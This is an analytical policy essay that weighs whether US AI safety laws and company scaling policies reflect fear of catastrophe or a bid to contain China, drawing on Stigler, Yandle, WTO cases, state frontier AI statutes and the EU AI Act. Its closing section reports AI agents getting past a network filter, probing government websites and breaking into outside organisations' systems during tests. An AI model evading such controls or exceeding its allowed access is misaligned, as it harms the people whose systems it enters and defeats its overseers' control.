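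By this standard, other executives' support for Amodei's September essay is weak evidence. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express that month, objected that the endorsements named no rate of progress and so "cost nothing". That is slightly too harsh, since journalists can quote an endorsement back at an executive who later speeds up. But if a promise to slow down doesn't say by how much, it's hard to show that someone has broken it.

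### Bootleggers and Baptists

A law that burdens domestic companies is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it looks, because companies sometimes welcome such laws. Trump, responding to Amodei's essay, asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sinha thinks the economist George Stigler had answered this question fifty years earlier by arguing that industries seek the regulation that benefits them.

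In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Established firms often prefer protection from new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control who may enter it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

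The theory implies that a large AI laboratory might support expensive safety tests because it can afford them and a start-up can't. Sinha similarly thinks that requiring a certificate for models with certain abilities would freeze the ranking of companies as it stood when the government adopted the requirement.

Stigler overstated his case, though. He admitted that some regulation plainly hurts the industry it applies to, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he treated this as exceptional. In a fiftieth-anniversary retrospective for ProMarket, a critic put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's paper. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. Few people would conclude that drug testing is a sham, for example, even though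 drug companies in the United States must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can afford this much more easily than small innovators.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. He had joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected businesses to want the costly ones removed. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives worried he might succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because this removed their legal competition for the day. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because they disapproved of drinking, which gave the laws a respectable public reason. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle came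 to think that social regulation lasts when two such different groups both demand it.

If he is right, we should expect a durable AI safety law to have support from both Baptists, who fear catastrophe, and bootleggers, who expect to make money from the law. The presence of bootleggers doesn't make the Baptists insincere, and the law can be unfair to competitors even if the Baptists are sincere.

Regulatory capture is also a different motive from containing China, because costly rules can keep out small American companies as well as Chinese ones. A law that favours the largest American firms is therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, but the favouritism doesn't do much to support the view that the law is meant to contain China.

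Sinha reports evidence on both sides of the capture question. He writes that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. They evidently expected the plan to work as Stigler would have predicted, although they had their own interests to protect. But the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and Sinha remarks that a company doesn't usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. That is a fair objection to the claim that Anthropic controls the US government, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic would profit from a particular rule, since unpopular companies can benefit from rules too.

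### A precedent from trade law

Trade lawyers deal with governments that say they are protecting the environment but may be protecting their own companies. Their solution is only an analogy for AI policy, but it's useful because tribunals have used it against both the United States and China.

Under Article XX(g) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the central treaty on trade in goods, a country may restrict trade to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, but only "in conjunction with restrictions on domestic production or consumption". A country that wants to conserve its fish, for example, can't stop foreigners from buying them while letting its own canneries buy as many as before.

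The World Trade Organization (WTO) applied this rule in the US–Gasoline case, which Venezuela and Brazil brought. The US Environmental Protection Agency had required sellers to keep their gasoline no dirtier than it was in 1990. American refiners could generally measure this against their own gasoline from that year, but most importers had to meet a standard based on the American average. An American refiner whose gasoline had been dirtier than average could therefore go on selling it in much of the country, while an importer of chemically identical gasoline could not.

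In 1996 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in such disputes, described the clause about domestic restrictions as "a requirement of even-handedness". The clause did not require identical treatment of domestic and imported goods. But the judges wrote that restricting only imports would be "naked discrimination" to protect local producers. The American rule passed this test because it also limited domestic gasoline.

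The United States lost anyway, under the opening words of Article XX, which forbid unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. American officials had argued that they couldn't easily verify the records of foreign refiners. The judges partly accepted this but found no sign that the officials had seriously sought help from the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments. The officials had also considered what a uniform standard would cost American refiners and apparently ignored the cost to foreign ones. The judges concluded that the officials must have foreseen the discrimination.

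To decide whether the exception applied, the judges looked at the design of the measure rather than at whether the air had actually become cleaner. They reasoned that causes are hard to establish and that the effects of a conservation measure may take years to appear. If the measure could not realistically help conservation in any situation, officials had very probably designed it for some other purpose.

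China lost a similar case in 2014, brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan. China had limited exports of tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, and defended the limits as conservation. The panel that first heard the case accepted that China had a comprehensive conservation policy, but found that the export quotas seemed designed to reserve supplies for Chinese users.

Several of China's arguments failed because they didn't match how the quotas worked. China said the quotas would discourage smuggling, but they also blocked legal exports above a fixed amount. It said they would encourage foreign buyers to look for other suppliers or substitutes, but the panel saw a risk that they would also encourage Chinese buyers to use more, since the material that foreigners couldn't buy stayed in China. China also capped extraction and production, but the panel found that the caps didn't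 count as restrictions on domestic production or consumption, and China did not appeal that finding.

On appeal, the WTO judges said that a government must impose a "real" restriction at home, and that a possible limit at some undefined time in the future is not enough. They also said that a tribunal can't simply accept a government's own description of its measure. Bond and Trachtman, in *China–Rare Earths*, add that the Appellate Body found no even-handedness requirement in Article XX(g) itself. "Even-handedness" is best understood as describing the need for real limits at home, not as an extra duty to divide the burden equally.

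In the rare earths case, China's conservation policy was separate from its export quotas, so the panel could accept the policy and still reject the quotas. Similarly, an American government could be sincerely worried about AI and still adopt a particular measure for a different reason, so we should judge each measure separately.

The analogy is limited because a US official would probably defend the chip restrictions under Article XXI of GATT, the security exception. It allows a government to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war or the supply of armed forces, and doesn't require matching restrictions at home. That makes sense for weapons, because nobody expects a country to disarm before it stops arming an enemy.

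The trade rules are a better guide to some AI dangers than others. A model that escapes human control would be dangerous whether it was built in California or Hangzhou, just as overfishing harms a species whoever does it. A government that cites loss of control but restricts only its rival therefore needs to explain why it has no restrictions at home. The lack of restrictions at home is easier to understand if the government's reason is that a hostile army might use AI. But that reason is about rivalry between states, which is closer to what the Chinese critics said the government was doing.

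### The five tests

The ideas above suggest five questions to ask about a measure. In the table below, a measure passes if the result is more likely when the motive is concern about catastrophe, and fails if the result is more likely when the motive is to keep an advantage over rivals. A measure that fails may still be good policy.

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every developer above the same level of computing power must test its models, including the adopter's own | Only Chinese developers face the limit |
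| Cost | A company delays a finished model that customers would pay for | The adopter gives up nothing, or only what it would gladly give up to beat China |
| Exit | Legislators must vote in public to repeal the rule, and it stays in force if a rival catches up | A company can rewrite its promise overnight, or the promise lapses when a rival draws level |
| Fit | A rule against AI-assisted bioweapons covers the models that could help someone make one | The rule misses those models and catches harmless ones made by competitors |
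| Reciprocity | Both countries accept the same limits and let each other's inspectors check them | One country demands limits or inspections that it refuses for itself |

Adding up the passes and failures as a score would be a mistake, because the tests overlap. A measure that binds only China will usually cost American laboratories little, so its failures on reach and on cost are largely the same fact. Counting both at full weight would repeat the error of multiplying dependent probabilities as if they were independent.

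The test of reach comes from the requirement of even-handedness. To apply it, we have to check which companies a rule affects in practice, not just how it is worded. Legislators could set a threshold that formally applies to everyone but that only foreign models exceed, or one that the largest domestic companies can comply with and small ones can't. The Appellate Body had the first possibility in mind when it distinguished real equality from merely formal equality, and Yandle's bootleggers would benefit from the second. A law that binds only domestic firms passes the test, but we should still check which of those firms lobbied for it.

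The cost test is the simplest form of the costly-signal argument. It depends on who pays and whether someone with the other motive would have paid too. A billion dollars in lost chip sales is weak evidence about the motives of a government that wanted to stop those sales anyway. A month's delay to an American company's best model might be stronger evidence, even if it cost less.

Exit draws on the idea of tied hands and on the judges' refusal to treat a possible future restriction as a real one. It works well for domestic restraints, because a company that wants credit for caution but plans to race will avoid promises it can't escape. It works badly for measures that restrict only rivals, since either motive would lead a government to keep a chip ban in place for years. A clause that releases a company when a rival catches up is also ambiguous, because a company that only wants to win will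 insist on it, but one that thinks the rival is reckless might ask for it too.

One kind of evidence is how well a measure fits the reason its supporters gave for it. Stigler applied this test to the quotas that limited American oil imports. They were supposed to ensure a domestic supply in wartime, but he argued that a tariff would have done this more economically and let the Treasury keep the profits. He also applied it to the truck weight limits of the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. With the same load, a truck that serves two stations does no more damage to the road per mile than a truck that serves one, but it can take business from the railway.

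Yet one bad rule shouldn't settle the matter. In Stigler's own data, states with better roads tended to allow heavier trucks, as we would expect if officials also cared about road damage. Legislators make honest mistakes, so a rule that fits its stated purpose poorly is most suspicious when critics had warned the drafters about the problem. As in the gasoline case, it makes sense to judge a law by what its drafters could predict, since five years without an AI catastrophe wouldn't show whether the law had prevented one.

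The American failure to approach Venezuela and Brazil suggests reciprocity as evidence of motive. If the danger is shared, a government worried about it has reason to want its rival to take the same precautions, and so to offer terms the rival could accept. But an offer is weak evidence of that worry if nobody could detect a breach. Sinha notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and he expects the same problem with a limit on AI self-improvement.

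An offer to limit AI development is therefore stronger evidence of concern about catastrophic risk if it includes inspections, and stronger still if the country making it would open its own laboratories first. Refusing to go first is weaker evidence of a wish to write the rules than it may seem in Beijing, because even a government terrified of losing control of AI might worry that inspectors would steal its designs.

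## Do the safety laws passed so far bind US firms as tightly as Chinese ones?

The American state laws on frontier AI apply equally to American and Chinese companies on paper, since none exempts foreign developers or singles out Chinese ones. In practice, they bind American companies more tightly. The Chinese models that outsiders can check used far too little computation to fall under these laws, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company in China. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to binding both countries' companies.

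### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

In August 2024, California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant at most $10 million and then $30 million.

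The bill would also have required the owners of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer renting enough machines to train a covered model planned to do so. This check would have applied to both Chinese and American companies renting chips in California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that a threshold based on size could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

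A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the shutdown duty, the audits and the ban on dangerous releases. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and the clause on fines doesn't apply to them.

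New York's legislature had also passed a bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments she negotiated brought it into line with California's law. New York gives developers less time than California does to report incidents and makes them file details of their owners. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

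Illinois restored both when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and requires that they be able to see unredacted documents.

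California then passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, neither of which requires developers to do anything. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for organisations that assess AI risks, but no developer has to hire one, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence.

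| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 FLOP costing over $100m, or fine-tunes one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing over $10m | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no unreasonably dangerous release | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500m revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1m per violation | January 1, 2026 |
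| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours and a filing on ownership | $1m, then $3m | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1m, then $3m | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | No developer, unless it volunteers | State criteria for organisations that assess AI | None for developers | January 1, 2027; criteria due by 2028 |
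| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Registration and independence | Removal from the register | Register due by 2029 |

### Could a Chinese company fall under these laws?

A Chinese company could meet every definition in the three frontier laws. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include any corporation or other nongovernmental group, regardless of nationality. The revenue test counts affiliates, so Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, would easily meet it. A Chinese government laboratory might be exempt because of the word "nongovernmental".

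The statutes do favour the US government in small ways. They exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, with no such exception for other governments, and they let developers redact documents to protect US national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These exceptions are arguably uneven, since they loosen the rules for American companies that work for their government, but they add nothing to what a Chinese company must do.

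The computing threshold matters much more. The usual estimate of training computation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training software works out how to correct the model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

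In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. With the same design, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 450 trillion tokens to reach it. The report's hardware figures make a large error unlikely. DeepSeek reports about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, which implies 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or about a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision. To reach 10^26 in those hours, each chip would have had to run several times faster than its maximum. The model could have crossed the threshold only if DeepSeek greatly understated the chips or the time it used.

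Chinese developers have since trained larger models. The Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026 and reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the threshold. The laws also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. To exceed the threshold, Zhipu would have had to use nearly fourteen times as much computation on later training as on the main run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the American company xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP on Grok 3 in 2025.

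Two models are too few to represent a whole country's developers. Newer ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, may be closer to the threshold, and outsiders can't apply the formula when a developer keeps its figures private. But a legislator who wanted to burden Chinese developers would hardly have chosen a threshold fifteen or thirty times higher than the best-documented Chinese models reach.

The threshold fits the stated danger less well. If a Chinese developer can get close to the frontier with much less computation, its model may be nearly as dangerous as an American one and still escape the law, as Newsom warned in his veto message. SB 53 states in its findings that models behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and it asks a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Lowering the threshold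 for everyone would be consistent with concern about catastrophe. If California instead wrote a definition that covered Chinese models but not similar American ones, that would be good evidence for the containment reading.

### The clause that New York dropped

The first version of the RAISE Act contained a clause that might have applied to a Chinese developer. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its maker had spent more than $5 million on computing, even if the smaller model did not itself reach 10^26 operations.

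DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, assuming it rented its chips at $2 an hour. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If New York could have shown that V3 was distilled from a model above the threshold, the clause might have covered it. DeepSeek would also have had to spend over $100 million on computing in total to count as a "large developer", and nobody outside the company could easily have checked its spending.

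The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) removed the clause by replacing the original article with one whose definitions don't mention distillation. By then American companies had complained for a year about Chinese distillation, so lawmakers who wanted to hold China back had an obvious reason to keep the clause. Its removal is evidence against that motive, but fairly weak evidence, because Hochul wanted to match California's law and the clause may just have been dropped along with the rest of the old text.

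### No office and nobody to fine

Suppose a Chinese company with enough revenue trained a model above the threshold and ignored the laws. New York's statute would apply if the model was "deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so posting its weights online for anyone to download would count. If a bank in Manhattan ran a downloaded copy on its own computers, the model would also be operating in New York.

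The duties would still fall on the Chinese company. The bank doesn't become a frontier developer by running or fine-tuning the model unless the bank itself uses more than 10^26 operations. An American company that publishes its weights has the same duties, but New York officials can find its offices and bank accounts.

The attorney general would first need a court with jurisdiction over the Chinese company. Paying customers in the state would be a stronger basis for jurisdiction than free downloads. If the state won, it would need to find the company's assets in the United States, because courts in one country generally refuse to collect another's penalties. The fine for failing to file the ownership statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with no American business could ignore. None of the three statutes expressly lets officials order an app store to remove the company's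 app or a website to take down its model.

Illinois's audits could also conflict with Chinese law. The state's attorney general may ask for the auditor's report, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval. The Chinese government could therefore prevent a willing developer from complying.

As a result, American companies pay for the system. New York and Illinois both divide the cost of running their schemes among large developers, and a developer that never files is unlikely to pay its share.

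### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. For new models, the duties began on August 2, 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

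That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so Chinese developers are much closer to it. On the estimates above, DeepSeek-V3 used a third of 10^25 FLOP and GLM-5 about two thirds, so a successor to GLM-5 trained with about 50% more computation would reach it. The European Commission can also decide that a smaller model is capable enough to carry systemic risk, which partly answers Newsom's objection to thresholds. The Act has lighter rules for downloadable models. A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation if the model carries no systemic risk, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

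European officials also have better enforcement tools than American states. The Commission can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. In most cases, a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

But the Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on August 2, 2026, so it is too early to tell whether officials will treat Chinese and American companies alike. Companies whose models were on the market before the duties began, as DeepSeek-V3 was, have until August 2027 to comply. The voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, gives an early hint of who takes the rules seriously. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was on the first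 list of signatories.

An Italian privacy case suggests what the Commission might face. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the model's weights.

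### Who fought the bills, and the argument about China

Opposition to the American bills came mainly from American companies and their allies. Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, according to the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, then a congresswoman from San Francisco, thought it would harm innovation and the American AI industry, while Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Musk did so even though his own company, xAI, was likely to train models large enough to fall under the bill. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later endorsed SB 53.

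The groups behind the bills look more like Yandle's Baptists. In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill. A legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025) lists three sponsors for SB 53, all advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Another analysis (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the sponsor of SB 813.

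PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that the audit requirement drew objections, and names TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, in the dispute. The bill still passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (MeriTalk, 2026).

Some opponents argued that such laws would help China. OpenAI wrote to SB 1047's author in August 2024 that only the federal government should regulate frontier AI, because it mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned in late 2025 against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author in the state assembly. It argued that state laws like his would slow American companies and let China win the race for AI.

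They are right that a law gives Chinese developers an advantage if it slows only American ones, but their argument is much weaker on the size of that advantage. SB 53 has no waiting period, so a developer can publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. SB 1047 would have cost developers more and might have delayed some releases, but the state laws in force are unlikely to determine who leads in AI.

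For the containment reading, which firms the laws burden matters more than how heavily. American opponents argued that these laws would help China, and legislators passed them anyway. Legislators would be more likely to do that if they were worried about the harms they listed than if they wanted to hold China back, though they could also have been responding to public anger at technology companies.

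### Can a domestic law be a bid to write the world's rules?

A supporter of the containment reading might answer that a law can bind foreign firms later, once other governments copy it. Other countries may adopt the definitions of the first country to define a "frontier model" or a "critical safety incident" in law. A Chinese official who thinks in terms of discourse power would then see a mild domestic law as a small burden accepted in return for influence over other countries' rules.

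In his signing statement, California's governor described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Within ten months two large states had adopted most of its wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model. But the states were trying to fill a gap in federal law, while federal officials were trying to stop them. Before signing the Illinois law, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", as the Daily Herald reports, and McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

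A state that wanted to write rules for the world would probably do more than pass a law at home. It might offer easier market access to companies that followed the same rules elsewhere, or send officials to help other governments draft similar laws. The three frontier laws contain no such provisions. They also borrow from earlier rules, including the threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden's 2023 executive order used for reporting. At least one American legislator was prepared to use foreign rules as well. A separate Illinois General Assembly bill from February 2026 would have let a developer comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements for frontier models.

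The laws do poorly on reciprocity, however. SB 53 lets a developer satisfy its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but has no such provision for equivalent foreign rules. A Chinese developer that had already registered its model and passed the government's tests at home would have to start again in California. This may be an oversight, since American states have little practice in negotiating with foreign regulators. But if Brazil or Indonesia copied the law word for word, Chinese companies there would have to follow definitions that no Chinese official had helped to write, even if California never intended that. Chinese experts do have a limited way to influence how the law is applied, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, and China takes part in the international committees that write them.

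The EU is a better example of the rule-setting motive. The AI Act's opening recitals include the aim of making the EU a global leader in trustworthy AI. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules through companies and foreign legislatures the "Brussels effect", and European politicians have often welcomed it. But the companies with the most to lose from the AI Act are mostly American, because they have the largest models and the most customers in Europe. Evidence that European politicians want to write the rules for everyone therefore isn't enough to show that they want to contain China.

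### Can the largest companies simply afford it?

The largest developers can easily afford to comply with the state laws, but the laws don't work as Stigler's theory would predict. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, with the stated aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A start-up that trains a very large model has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, which costs little compared with the training.

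The low cost also makes these laws weaker evidence of sincerity. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that mostly requires companies to continue what they are doing is easy for them to accept and for legislators to support. Large companies may also prefer a mild law because it makes a strict one less likely. SB 53 blocks cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Audits may be more expensive. When California's legislators considered AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that audits were costly and the auditing industry was still developing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

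SB 53 adds a penalty for companies that break their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it. Before SB 53, such a complaint would have brought only bad publicity, but now the attorney general can ask a court for a fine. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

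## Do the AI companies' self-imposed limits cost them anything?

The limits have slowed the companies and probably reduced their sales. It's hard to say by how much, because the companies usually decide for themselves when a limit begins and what would end it. They have written their safety policies so that they can relax the limits if competitors don't adopt similar ones. Their closest competitors are American, so commercial rivalry seems a likelier reason for these provisions than a wish to contain China.

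### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards at each level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

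By the exit test, this was a strong promise for a voluntary one, because Anthropic would have had to pause even if nobody else did.

Anthropic loosened some details of its safety policy first. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had set only general thresholds for level 4, without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website but left it out of its main list of revisions.

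In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if other developers did not. Williams and Freund report that the company argued some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers share them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own duties, which are mainly to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

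Meeting the roadmap's goals is less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than a pause would be. By April, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

One of the people behind the new version defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author conceded that readers had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

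Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but its promise now lapses when a competitor catches up, which makes the result of the exit test ambiguous. The new policy is therefore much weaker evidence of fear than the 2023 version was.

The change also limits what California can enforce. SB 53 punishes a developer that breaks its published framework, but Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for that law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that this document has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the episode shows that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". The attorney general could presumably fine Anthropic only for breaking the one written for the law.

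### Does "competitor" mean a Chinese company?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also has an escape clause, which allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind is vaguer. In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

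None of these terms singles out Chinese companies. OpenAI and DeepMind refer to other developers in general. Anthropic put its conditions in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which it kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The 2023 version was closer to what a Chinese critic would expect. Anthropic wrote then that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the current policy, Anthropic could lose the lead that would oblige it to pause if OpenAI released a good model.

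American companies are also much more likely than Chinese ones to trigger these clauses. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimated in his November essay that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, Anthropic will nearly always lose its lead to another American company first.

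China matters more to Amodei's case against stopping altogether. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do. His other reasons are the technology's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. His answer would show whether he objects mainly because of China or because of the other two reasons.

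### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 did interrupt its work, but they came after its AI agents had misbehaved. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model at the time.

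On September 20 an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

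Something similar happened at Anthropic in August. The company had just disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped its external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

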